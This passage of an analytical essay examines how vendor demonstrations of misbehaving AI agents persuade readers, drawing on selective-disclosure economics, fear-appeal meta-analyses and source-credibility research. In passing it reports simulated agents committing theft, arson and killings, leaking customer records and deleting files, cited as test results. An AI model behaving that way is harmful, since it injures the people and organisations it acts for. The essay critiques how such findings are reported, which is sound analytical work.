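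Milgrom's proof is more general. Any seller can disclose everything, so every seller gets at least what full disclosure would bring. Since the buyer's expectations must also be right on average, no seller can gain by hiding something.

The argument depends on the buyer being able to detect that the seller is withholding something. Milgrom acknowledged that this assumption is extreme, because it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders normally don't know how many runs a company made. Lou's *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) models this more realistic situation, in which the sender can prove that each result he shows is real but not that he has shown them all.

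Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the few that favour him most, and the buyer allows for this. News coverage imposes a similar limit, because a story has room for only one or two incidents. A vendor can then find a stronger example by doing more runs. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) points out that when data are plentiful and easy to obtain, people may collect more than they need purely to persuade. A short test in a simulated office is easy to repeat, but a 15-day run of a simulated town is less so.

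### People are not sceptical enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

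A company that publishes its most dramatic run, however, is selecting evidence rather than staying silent. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection on 414 students in New York in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, each equally likely, and saw some balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver one ball, or three in some versions, and earned more the more confident the receiver became that the urn was red.

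When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average, which matches Bayes' rule. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, receivers lowered their estimate to 64%. They were right to lower it, but should have lowered it further. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99% of the time, so if every sender showed the best ball available, an A would be almost no evidence of a red urn and the right estimate would be about 50%. Some senders were more scrupulous, which made an A slightly more informative, but receivers' estimates in this version of the game were still about ten percentage points too high on average.

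Farina and colleagues could explain the pattern by assuming that some receivers understand selection and others take evidence at face value. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a "naive belief" as what a receiver would think if she assumed that the sender had disclosed every result. In the example of the failing agent, the naive reader reaches 83% however many runs the vendor made.

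The students had advantages that newspaper readers lack. They knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, and they learned the truth after each of the 30 rounds. Readers of a story about rogue agents seldom learn how many runs there were or whether the danger was as common as it seemed, so they may well adjust less than the students did. On the other hand, readers may already distrust technology companies, while the students had no strong feelings about the urns in their experiment.

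A receiver who dismissed every selection as cherry-picked would also have been mistaken, because they would have ignored information from honest senders. In the version where senders showed three balls out of 50, about 17% avoided showing misleading balls when the urn was yellow, even though this lowered their earnings. Some vendors may be equally scrupulous, but a reader can't identify them from a single alarming result.

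### Rare failures can still matter

A defender of demonstrations could reply that rare failures still matter. If agents carry out millions of tasks, even a very rare failure will happen many times, and some failures are expensive.

The reply is correct but incomplete. Expected harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate and the average cost of a failure. Suppose companies give agents a million tasks a month, one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $20,000. That makes 100 failures and $2 million in losses a month, or $2 per task. Monitoring that cost 50 cents per task and prevented half of the failures would prevent $1 of losses per task, so it would be well worth buying.

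But if one task in a million goes wrong, the expected loss falls to 2 cents per task, and the same monitoring would cost 50 cents to save 1 cent. A demonstration that only proves the failure can happen fits both cases. The reply shows that precautions can be worthwhile even when the failure rate is low, but it doesn't show that a buyer can decide without knowing the rate. Even an honest report of one failure in 50 runs would leave the rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Over a million tasks, that range runs from about 500 failures to more than 100,000.

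A good defence of staging failures deliberately is that ordinary tests are often too small to reveal rare ones. A tester who made 300 ordinary runs would have only a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. By giving agents conflicting instructions or tempting tools, the tester can find out with much less testing what kinds of failure to guard against. However, the failure rate under such pressure is not the rate in ordinary use. If the harm would be irreversible, a company may reasonably take precautions before anyone has measured the ordinary rate.

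### What would make a demonstration more informative

The most useful information a seller could add to a demonstration is the total number of runs, including uneventful ones, along with how many failed and what counted as a failure. Irregular's "meaningful fraction of runs", for example, could have been 2% or 60%.

Adding more examples is a poor substitute for reporting how often a behavior occurs. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, when senders had ten balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between receivers' estimates and the truth from 0.26 to 0.62. With 50 balls, the correlation did not improve, because senders could usually find three misleading balls as easily as one. Similarly, a vendor with hundreds of runs could fill a report with alarming transcripts of a rare failure.

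Readers also need a reason to believe the count. A vendor could publish its plan before testing, including the number of runs, or let an outsider keep the logs. One press release is not enough to prove that a vendor chose selectively what to disclose. Farina and colleagues note that such proof requires either direct evidence, such as an audit of how the sender made that choice, or a pattern across repeated disclosures.

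Full prompts let outsiders see whether an agent followed, misread or ignored an instruction. For example, the prompts and logs that Emergence AI released let an outsider confirm that a crime took place and read what the software had sent the agent beforehand. But the logs cover only the representative runs, so they are much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

Comparing conditions helps to identify why an agent misbehaves. The company argues that an agent's model matters more than its role, because the "risk researcher" committed crimes in 0.07% of its actions when running on Claude and 3.6% when running on Grok. But the Claude version lived in the mixed town and the Grok version among other Grok agents. The company itself maintains that neighbours change how an agent behaves, so the difference could come from the model, the neighbours or both. To isolate the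 model's effect, the company would have to put Claude and Grok in the same role in the same town, and repeat this many times.

An outside team that repeats a company's test can catch mistakes and quirks in the company's set-up, and it has less reason to stop at the most dramatic result. Repeating a test can be difficult with commercial models because their makers withdraw old versions. Emergence AI promises to name the closest available successor when that happens. But if the successor behaved peacefully, nobody could tell whether the model had improved or the original result had been a fluke, so the best time to repeat a test is while the original model is still available.

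## What frightening messages do to beliefs and behaviour

A demonstration can frighten people even if it doesn't show how often agents fail. Psychologists have studied the effects of frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns. A fear appeal describes a threat to get people to adopt a recommended response. An example is a warning about lung cancer that gives smokers a number to call for help. A governance vendor's demonstration fits the definition if it comes with advice to install something, but a newspaper story about the same demonstration often describes only the threat.

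### How people respond to a threat

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. In this model, people first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them (Allen and Witte, 2004, *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*). If they find the threat trivial or unlikely, they ignore the rest of the message.

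Someone who finds a threat serious becomes afraid, and her fear makes her consider whether she can do anything about the threat. Her answer depends on response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that she can carry it out. An efficacy message is the part of a warning that supports these beliefs. If a warning lacks one, she relies on her past experience.

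If people frightened by a message think its advice would work and that they can follow it, they try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. If they doubt either, they try to control their fear instead. They may deny the risk, avoid thinking about it, or decide that somebody is trying to manipulate them and reject the message, which psychologists call reactance.

In the model, perceived threat and perceived efficacy multiply, so increasing the threat motivates protective action only in people who believe that something will help.

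Suppose an office manager reads that an agent leaked customer records in a test. If her firm uses no agents, she will probably ignore the article. If it uses several and the article describes a control she can switch on, she may do so. If the article offers no remedy, she may tell herself that it was only a test.

Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers introduced in 1975, uses the same beliefs about threat and efficacy. It adds that people weigh the threat against the benefits of carrying on as before, and the remedy against the money and effort it takes. The theory suits a corporate buyer, who has to compare the risk from agents with the labour they save, and the protection that monitoring provides with its price. Allen and Witte criticise the theory for explaining why people follow a warning but not what happens when a warning fails.

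### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses of fear appeals, which combine the results of many experiments, usually report *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). Suppose people rate their intention to buy a monitoring product from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A *d* of 0.3 means that people who saw the frightening message scored 0.45 points higher on average. The average person in that group would score higher than about 62% of the other group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

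*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined more than a hundred articles. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour, which left six. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) analysed attitudes and intentions as well as behaviour, in 248 samples with 27,372 people. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) used 158 comparisons with 19,736 people to separate self-efficacy from response efficacy.

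| Meta-analysis | Effect of the frightening message (*d*) | How efficacy changed the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | About 0.2 to 0.3, converted from correlations | Strong fear with weak efficacy produced the most defensiveness |
| Peters and colleagues | 0.31 when efficacy was high | Threat had no effect when efficacy was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy message, 0.21 without |
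| Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.31 | 0.35 with a claim that the remedy works, 0.18 without |

Peters and colleagues also found that efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They concluded that campaigners should use threatening messages only if pilot studies show that the campaign makes people feel able to respond.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that telling people they could take the recommended action made no difference. This is weak evidence that self-efficacy is unimportant, because two-thirds of the messages contained no such information and only one experiment varied self-efficacy independently of response efficacy, the belief that the action works.

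The average effects are small. The 2015 analysis found an average *d* of 0.29, which raises the odds of acting by about 69% under the conversion the team used. If 20% of people would have acted anyway, about 30% would act after the message. PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) quoted Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the analysis, as saying that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", which the average result doesn't support. She also said that the effect was small and that fear appeals were no panacea.

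### Why the analyses disagree

In Sciencer (2016), Peters blamed the conflicting results on earlier reviewers, who he said had not selected studies rigorously enough. His team's selection rules allowed a direct test of whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy, but the six studies they included are too few to settle the dispute. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they mostly compared messages from different experiments. The experiments that included an efficacy message may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

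The two studies also tested different things. Peters and colleagues looked at what happens when efficacy is low, whereas Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at messages that didn't mention it. A smoker who sees a frightening advertisement with no advice still knows she could stop smoking. Leaving out the remedy may therefore do much less harm than making people feel helpless.

The difference can be large, as in an experiment by Smalec and Klingle (2000) on messages about getting help for someone with bulimia. One version said that talking to a helper would be easy, and the other said it would be difficult. Tannenbaum and colleagues' database lists an effect size (*d*) of 1.40 for the reassuring version and −0.60 for the discouraging one. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so the exact sizes are very uncertain.

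Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but this conclusion is about averages for whole categories of message. About 85% of the variation between the results they analysed reflected real differences rather than chance. If the true effects follow a bell curve, a rough calculation from their figures suggests that about a quarter of the messages had effects below zero.

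They also left out defensive reactions such as denial. Allen and Witte included them and found that stronger fear appeals correlated at 0.20 with defensive reactions and 0.15 with behaviour. A message can therefore persuade people on average while making some of them reject it. Allen and Witte found no significant interaction between threat and efficacy in persuasion, though they thought they might have had too few studies to detect one. Strong threats persuaded more than weak ones even when efficacy was low, which does not fit Witte's own model well.

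Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could have inflated all these averages. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of it, but only 9% of their articles were unpublished. One of Bigsby and Albarracín's tests suggested some bias, though correcting for it barely changed the estimate. Their analysis reused more than half of the sample from the 2015 analysis, so it isn't an independent check.

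Organisations still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, an American prevention group, considers them ineffective.

### Buyers can act, but most people cannot

Nobody has tested these theories on demonstrations of misbehaving agents, but by analogy they suggest that corporate buyers should respond most. A buyer learns about a threat to her own company and can buy a product that may reduce it, and vendors' sales copy often presents the threat and the product together. Buying is also a single decision, at least at first. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for messages that recommended a one-time action and 0.21 for a repeated one. After the purchase, somebody still has to read the alerts every day, and a fear appeal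 may do less to encourage that.

If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, the claim that the remedy works is especially persuasive. *Emergence World* never tested the remedy it recommends, but a frightened buyer could easily treat evidence of the problem as evidence that the remedy works.

Members of the public can do little besides avoid AI products and vote. The extended parallel process model predicts that people who feel threatened and helpless will avoid the subject or reject the warning.

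Many people may not feel threatened when they read about ten agents burning down a simulated town, because the agents pose no obvious danger to them. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, messages that stressed only how severe a harm was had an average effect of 0.23, compared with 0.39 for messages that also stressed the audience's own risk. For behaviour alone, the researchers could not rule out that messages that stressed only severity had no effect.

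Researchers who apply the model may also mistake a sensible reader for a defensive one. A person who dismisses a demonstration as hype may be protecting herself from fear, or she may have noticed that the company didn't publish a failure rate. Without that rate, researchers can't assume she is wrong, whereas they could if she denied the dangers of smoking.

Making a demonstration more lurid might not help the vendor much either. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no difference in effect between moderate and high levels of fear in the 21 samples that compared them directly. Early theorists had expected moderate fear to persuade best, because extreme fear would drive people away, while others had expected more fear always to work better. The estimate from the 21 samples was imprecise, but it suggests that adding virtual deaths to a demonstration could bring a vendor more coverage without making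 buyers more willing to act.

### How far the health findings transfer

Most of the people in these experiments were young, and 145 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis consisted of university students. Corporate buyers are usually older, spend their company's money and need colleagues to agree. Participants also had to pay attention to the message, whereas Allen and Witte point out that people at home may change the channel.

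The effect of frightening messages also depends on their topic. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for messages about cancer but only 0.06 for those about the environment. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 0.24 for environmental and social topics combined. The difference may arise because individuals can do little about many environmental problems, but there were too few studies to show this. Individuals may also be able to do little about misbehaving agents.

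Frightening people doesn't guarantee that they will act. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) analysed 13 experiments on road safety messages and found that the messages made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64. But in the 27 samples on driving safety that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, the average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.11, not reliably different from zero.

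Experiments on computer security are closer to the subject. *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges* (Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues, 2019) tested warnings on 2,024 internet users in five European countries. Some people read about the harm that careless behaviour could cause, some read about how to protect themselves, and some read both. The threat and the advice each made people behave more securely, but the advice worked significantly better, and it worked as well alone as with the threat.

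That result fits poorly with the finding of Peters and colleagues that efficacy helps only when the threat is high. One possible explanation is that internet users already worry about fraud, so they need instructions more than another warning. A larger experiment in the same countries also supports giving advice. In *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages*, Van Bavel and Rodriguez-Priego asked 5,065 people to buy something from a mock online shop and found that telling them what steps to take made them behave more securely.

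Threatening messages can still be useful. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which people behaved more securely after a message about what they could lose. People with more trusting beliefs behaved less securely, so a warning that reduces trust may sometimes make people safer.

*Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) shows why researchers should measure behaviour as well as intentions. Among people whose passwords had been exposed in a data breach, a threat alone made them more likely to say they would change their password than no appeal did, and a threat combined with advice made them more likely to actually change it. Some had trouble when they tried, and others had no account with the breached site.

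A company that wants to monitor its agents faces obstacles, such as getting a budget approved and connecting a monitoring product to its existing systems. A vendor that surveyed buyers straight after a frightening demonstration would therefore probably overestimate its future sales.

### Concrete harms and catastrophic ones

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to warnings about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children rather than human extinction. Their reasons are that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives.

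An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Overall, they found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about existential risk least compelling.

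The ranking can help a campaigner choose between these messages, but it doesn't show that any of them would make people act. Participants didn't have to sign a petition or contact a politician, and there was no comparison group that saw no message. The focus groups suggest caution even about the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they often thought retraining was their own responsibility. In the terms of the extended parallel process model, they took the threat seriously but did not see political action as the response.

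The argument that reminders of death make people defensive is also weaker than it looks. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from terror management theory, which makes this argument, and found support for none of them. When researchers measured the response on the same day, messages that mentioned death were still persuasive, with an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that didn't. The difference was not statistically significant. Extinction messages may do badly for another reason, such as seeming remote or offering people nothing to do.

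Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaign organisations and aim to build public demand for regulation. They didn't test messages about agents. If their finding extends to agents, a test in which an agent leaks a patient's records should move people more than a warning that agents could one day take over. *Emergence World* falls somewhere in between, because it shows familiar crimes such as theft and arson in the unfamiliar setting of a simulated town.

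### Persuasion without calibration

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories partly because people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They consider such stories useful for raising public concern "regardless of how common they may be". Using these stories may help campaigners, but it could make people's estimates of the risk less accurate.

The meta-analyses don't measure accuracy either. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as effective if it moved people in the direction it recommended, so an exaggerated warning could score higher than an accurate one. Their database includes a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer on drug warnings. Warnings about marijuana hardly changed people's intentions (*d* = −0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among those who did), while warnings about a fictional drug had a large effect (*d* = 1.66).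 People may be easiest to frighten about a danger they know nothing about, which is a reason for care in warning them about AI agents, although this was a single experiment.

Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022), in *When information security depends on font size*, measured how much a warning's seriousness and its appearance each affect people's responses. They sent 1,486 British participants to a fictitious online sex shop that asked permission to use cookies, small files that can track what visitors do. Some participants also saw a warning that advised them to decline. The serious version said the site could record their activity and share it with other companies, while the other version described something harmless. Each version appeared in large or small type.

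Without a warning, 22% of participants declined the cookies. In large type, the serious warning raised this to 61% and the harmless one to 42%. In small type, the serious warning raised it to 40%, while the harmless one made no significant difference. Participants therefore paid some attention to what the warning said, but the harmless warning in large type had about the same effect as the serious one in small type. A minor failure by an agent could similarly worry people as much as a serious one if it got a bigger headline.

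## How people judge a warning from someone who profits from it

Readers who can't check a test of AI agents have to judge the people who ran it. Psychologists call this judgement source credibility and divide it into expertise (whether the speaker knows the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the speaker would tell it). A governance vendor may seem much more expert than trustworthy, because readers can believe it knows how agents fail but doubt it would be as quick to publish a test in which the agents behaved well.

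### Whether honesty counts for more than competence

In McGinnies and Ward's *Better Liked than Right* (1980), people read the same message from a source described as expert or inexpert, and as trustworthy or untrustworthy. A source with both qualities was the most persuasive, but trustworthiness mattered more than expertise. A vendor that people consider knowledgeable but self-interested would therefore lack the more persuasive quality.

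Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies that differed in five features. A company with the worst version of every feature got about 2.9. Fully explaining how its technology worked added 1.8 points, and considering the benefits to society while listening to customers added 1.5. Technology that could handle a wide variety of complex conditions added only 0.14. The researchers suggest that people assumed the technology would be good enough for their ordinary needs.

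A company buying software to stop its agents from leaking data can't make that assumption, so competence probably matters more to corporate buyers than it did to these participants. It is also a little worrying that participants valued explanations even though the descriptions didn't say that an ordinary person could understand them or that anyone had checked them. They apparently gave a company credit just for explaining itself. A vendor could similarly gain trust by publishing its logs, even among people who never read them.

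### How long distrust lasts

In the best-known experiment on source credibility, Hovland and Weiss (1951, *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*) gave Yale students articles on four current questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Each article named its source at the end. Some students read that the submarine article was by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the development of the atomic bomb, while others read that the same text came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of students had rated Oppenheimer as trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

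The main results come from 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Each read two articles from trusted sources and two from distrusted ones. The net change in the table is the percentage of cases in which a student's opinion moved towards the article's position, minus the percentage in which it moved away.

| | Trusted sources | Distrusted sources |
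|---|---|---|
| Net change immediately after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Further change over four weeks (percentage points) | −10.7 | +7.4 |
| Net change after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, immediately | 84.0% | 81.5% |
| Factual questions answered correctly, after four weeks | 64.5% | 66.7% |

The students learned as many facts from sources they distrusted as from sources they trusted, but at first they were much less willing to accept the distrusted sources' conclusions. Four weeks later, that difference had disappeared. The source also affected how they judged the evidence. Among students who didn't already agree with an article, 50% thought the facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, compared with 37% when it was not.

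The averages combine topics with very different results. Oppenheimer produced a net change of 36% and *Pravda* none. On the future of cinemas, however, a film gossip columnist whom only 21% of students trusted produced slightly more change than *Fortune* magazine. With about 30 readings for each source, this difference could be chance. Students may also have thought the columnist knew about films, since the sources differed in expertise as well as honesty.

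Hovland had already noticed delayed persuasion in research on American army films during the Second World War, and he and his colleagues called it the sleeper effect. They first supposed that people remember a claim but forget who made it. The Yale results didn't fit this well, since most of the students could still name the distrusted sources after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed that the connection between source and claim weakens. A student may still answer *Pravda* when asked who wrote the article on submarines, but no longer think of *Pravda* when someone mentions submarines.

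### How reliable the sleeper effect is

Later researchers had trouble reproducing the effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes it as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" and reports 16 experiments testing when it occurs. The researchers found it mostly when people received the reason for doubt after the message. They proposed that a message and a reason to doubt it fade at different rates, and that what people read first tends to last longer.

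*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets, mostly from university students. Agreement with messages from trusted sources declined over time, with an average *d* of −0.21. Agreement with messages that came with a reason for doubt rose slightly, by 0.08, but it rose just as much among people who had received no message. On average, then, the gap between trusted and distrusted speakers narrowed because the trusted speakers lost influence, while the distrusted ones gained hardly any.

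Agreement later rose more clearly, by about 0.25, when the reason for doubt came last and people were able and motivated to think about the message. It rose by 0.22 when the reason for doubt was a note saying that the message was false, but by only 0.02 when it was an untrustworthy source. Timing may explain part of this difference, since the notes always came at the end. But even when researchers revealed an untrustworthy source at the end, agreement rose by only 0.09, and the margin of error included zero.

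These findings give only weak support to the idea that a vendor's warning becomes more convincing as people forget who issued it. They better support a simpler concern, that a warning can persuade people even when they distrust its source. People who had a reason for doubt were still more persuaded than people who had received no message, by 0.19 immediately and 0.30 later. An alarming claim can therefore still persuade people after they forget its source, even if it doesn't become more convincing.

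The office manager in the earlier example might read that agents in a test leaked customer records and learn in the last paragraph that the company that ran the test sells monitoring. A month later, a colleague suggests giving an agent access to the customer database. She remembers the leak but may not think of the company's motive unless someone mentions it. Overlooking the motive would leave her too worried if the company exaggerated, but it would help her if the claim was accurate, because doubting it would have misled her.

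Reporters may not be able to prevent this by mentioning the motive at the start. Kumkale and Albarracín found that people who learned of a reason to doubt a message before receiving it were still persuaded, and stayed persuaded. Reminding people later may work better. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, which the meta-analysis includes, agreement with a distrusted speaker fell slightly when people were reminded of the speaker before giving their opinions again, and rose slightly when they weren't. Neither change was statistically reliable, but a newspaper that returns to an old demonstration can easily repeat who ran it and what they sell.

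People who hear a warning secondhand may never learn who issued it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on false news, describes someone who sees a labelled article and later gets the same article from a friend without the label. Similarly, people who watched an Instagram video about Grok killing everyone in the Emergence simulation could easily have missed that a company selling safety controls had designed the simulation. Laboratory experiments on the sleeper effect probably understate this problem, because every participant learns the reason for doubt at least once.

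### When people notice that someone is selling

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn to deal with attempts to influence them. They build up beliefs, which the model calls persuasion knowledge, about what advertisers and salespeople want, which tactics they use and how well those tactics work. Recognising a tactic changes its meaning. For example, a reader takes a story about an agent deleting a company's files as a warning. If she then notices a link to a product that prevents this, she also sees the story as an advertisement. She may discount the story, think less of the seller, or decide that the advertisement is true.

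People don't always use what they know about persuasion, because working out someone's motives takes attention. In *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) studied how people judge a salesperson who flatters a customer. Both customers and onlookers distrusted flattery before a purchase, when the motive was obvious. When the flattery came after the purchase and the motive was less obvious, customers who were busy dealing with the salesperson tended to accept it as sincere, while onlookers with attention to spare were more suspicious.

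A vendor's own website will probably put even a hurried reader on guard, because people know that companies use their websites to sell. A news story that attributes the company's test to "researchers" leaves out the company's motive for running it, and someone skimming the story on a phone is unlikely to look for one. People who hear about a demonstration second-hand may therefore be the least suspicious of it.

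*Vigilant Against Manipulation* found that when a brand's advertising gave some hint of manipulation, people focused on avoiding losses judged the brand less favourably than people focused on making gains. The two groups didn't differ when the manipulation was obvious or when there was no sign of it. Avoiding losses is a large part of a security chief's job, so security chiefs may notice a subtle sales pitch that a colleague looking for ways to use agents would miss. No known study has tested this on security chiefs.

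Most studies find that persuasion knowledge makes people resist a message and think less of the marketer. But Eisend and Tarrahi (2021), in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, point out that the results vary considerably, so the average loss of credibility found in advertising research may not apply to vendors' warnings.

The closest parallel in advertising is sponsored content, which is paid material that looks like journalism or an ordinary post. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers on how people respond to labels disclosing that a company paid for the content. The labels made people more aware of the attempt to persuade them and more resistant to it, and lowered their opinion of the brand and the content's credibility. A news report about a vendor's demonstration carries no such label,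 because the vendor hasn't paid for it, so the company's message reaches readers with the newspaper's credibility.

In four studies reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) found that thinking about a seller's tactics could make the seller more credible. A person who knows how sellers usually behave can recognise one who is behaving better. For example, a buyer who expects vendors to publish only their most alarming results might be impressed by one that also reports how many runs were uneventful.

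### Why people believe statements that cost the speaker something

*On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) showed that a disreputable speaker can be convincing when he argues against his own interest. Participants read an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal about how much power the police and prosecutors should have. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for less power, which would have suited him. When he argued for more, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. Participants could see no selfish reason for that position, though they hadn't come to admire him.

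Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) examined the reasoning behind such judgements in *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from a polluting company. The speech was more persuasive when the politician had a background in business or was addressing supporters of business, because participants then expected him to take the company's side. When he didn't, they concluded that the facts must have been strong enough to overcome his bias.

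The study distinguished two kinds of bias. A speaker with a knowledge bias knows only part of the truth, perhaps because of his background, while one with a reporting bias knows the truth but has a reason not to tell it, such as wanting to please his audience. People who suspected a reporting bias thought the politician was insincere, but those who suspected a knowledge bias could consider him honest but one-sided.

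A vendor of AI governance tools can overstate how often agents misbehave for two reasons. Its staff may sincerely overestimate the problem because they spend every day trying to make agents misbehave, and the company earns more if customers share that belief. People who accuse a vendor of hype usually mean that it is exaggerating on purpose, but an honest vendor could still overestimate the danger. Data on agents in ordinary use might correct that error.

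### Vendors and developers as witnesses

A vendor's warning serves its own interest, so it is weak evidence that the danger is serious. A model developer's warning about its own product looks like stronger evidence, because it could put off customers. The example below uses Bayes' rule to show how much this difference can matter. A reader starts with a 20% belief that a danger is serious, then hears one warning. The percentages for each speaker are invented.

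| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is minor | Reader's new probability of "serious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A governance vendor | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| A developer that expects to lose customers | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| A developer that expects to benefit | 50% | 30% | 29% |

A vendor that profits from a warning would probably give it whether or not the danger was real, so readers learn little from it. An AI developer that expects to lose customers by giving the warning would hardly ever do so without good reason, so its warning should change readers' minds. But if readers think the developer expects to benefit, they should treat its warning much like the vendor's.

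A developer can benefit from alarm in two main ways. A model that is dangerous because it can break into computer systems must also be very capable, so a warning can also advertise the model. Warnings can also lead to rules that favour a large developer, such as a licence that its small competitors can't afford. Critics have accused developers of both motives. Such an accusation removes the special reason for believing a company that seems to be speaking against its own interest, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

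A warning can work as a boast, depending on what the company admits. Saying that its model found a way into a secure system makes the model sound impressive, while admitting that it failed to notice for three days makes the company sound careless. Readers can reasonably give more weight to the embarrassing parts of a developer's report than to the impressive ones. They should give less credit for a confession the company couldn't have avoided, for instance because the victim of a break-in was about to make it public.

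A governance vendor can also report findings that go against its commercial interest, such as that an agent behaved well under pressure, that a developer's built-in safeguards were sufficient, or that its own product missed an attack. Emergence AI did this to a small degree when it included caveats about its simulation. When reporters leave out such caveats, readers lose a reason to trust the company.

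A seller may also admit a minor fault to make a larger claim more believable. Advertisers have long known that mentioning a drawback can make an advertisement more credible. Readers can check whether the admission would change a buyer's decision. A vendor risks far fewer sales by admitting that its dashboard is plain than by publishing how many attacks its product missed.

### Why disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire

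Readers can't allow for a motive they don't know about, so an obvious remedy is to have vendors disclose their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In their experiment, estimators guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar more closely, each suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and some of their estimators learned about this conflict of interest.

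Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure made advisers exaggerate more, and estimators who knew about the conflict did not discount the advice enough to offset this. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who did not know about it, while their advisers earned more.

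The researchers had two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount his suggestion may raise it to compensate. He may also feel less obliged to be fair once he has warned them. The estimators knew which way the advice was biased but not by how much, and a number is hard to ignore once someone has suggested it.

Readers of a vendor's demonstration are in a similar position. If the company discloses that it sells agent monitoring, they know which way the result may be biased, but they can't tell by how much without a count of runs and failures. The disclosure could even do harm if the vendor assumes readers will discount what it publishes and so feels free to publish its most lurid result.

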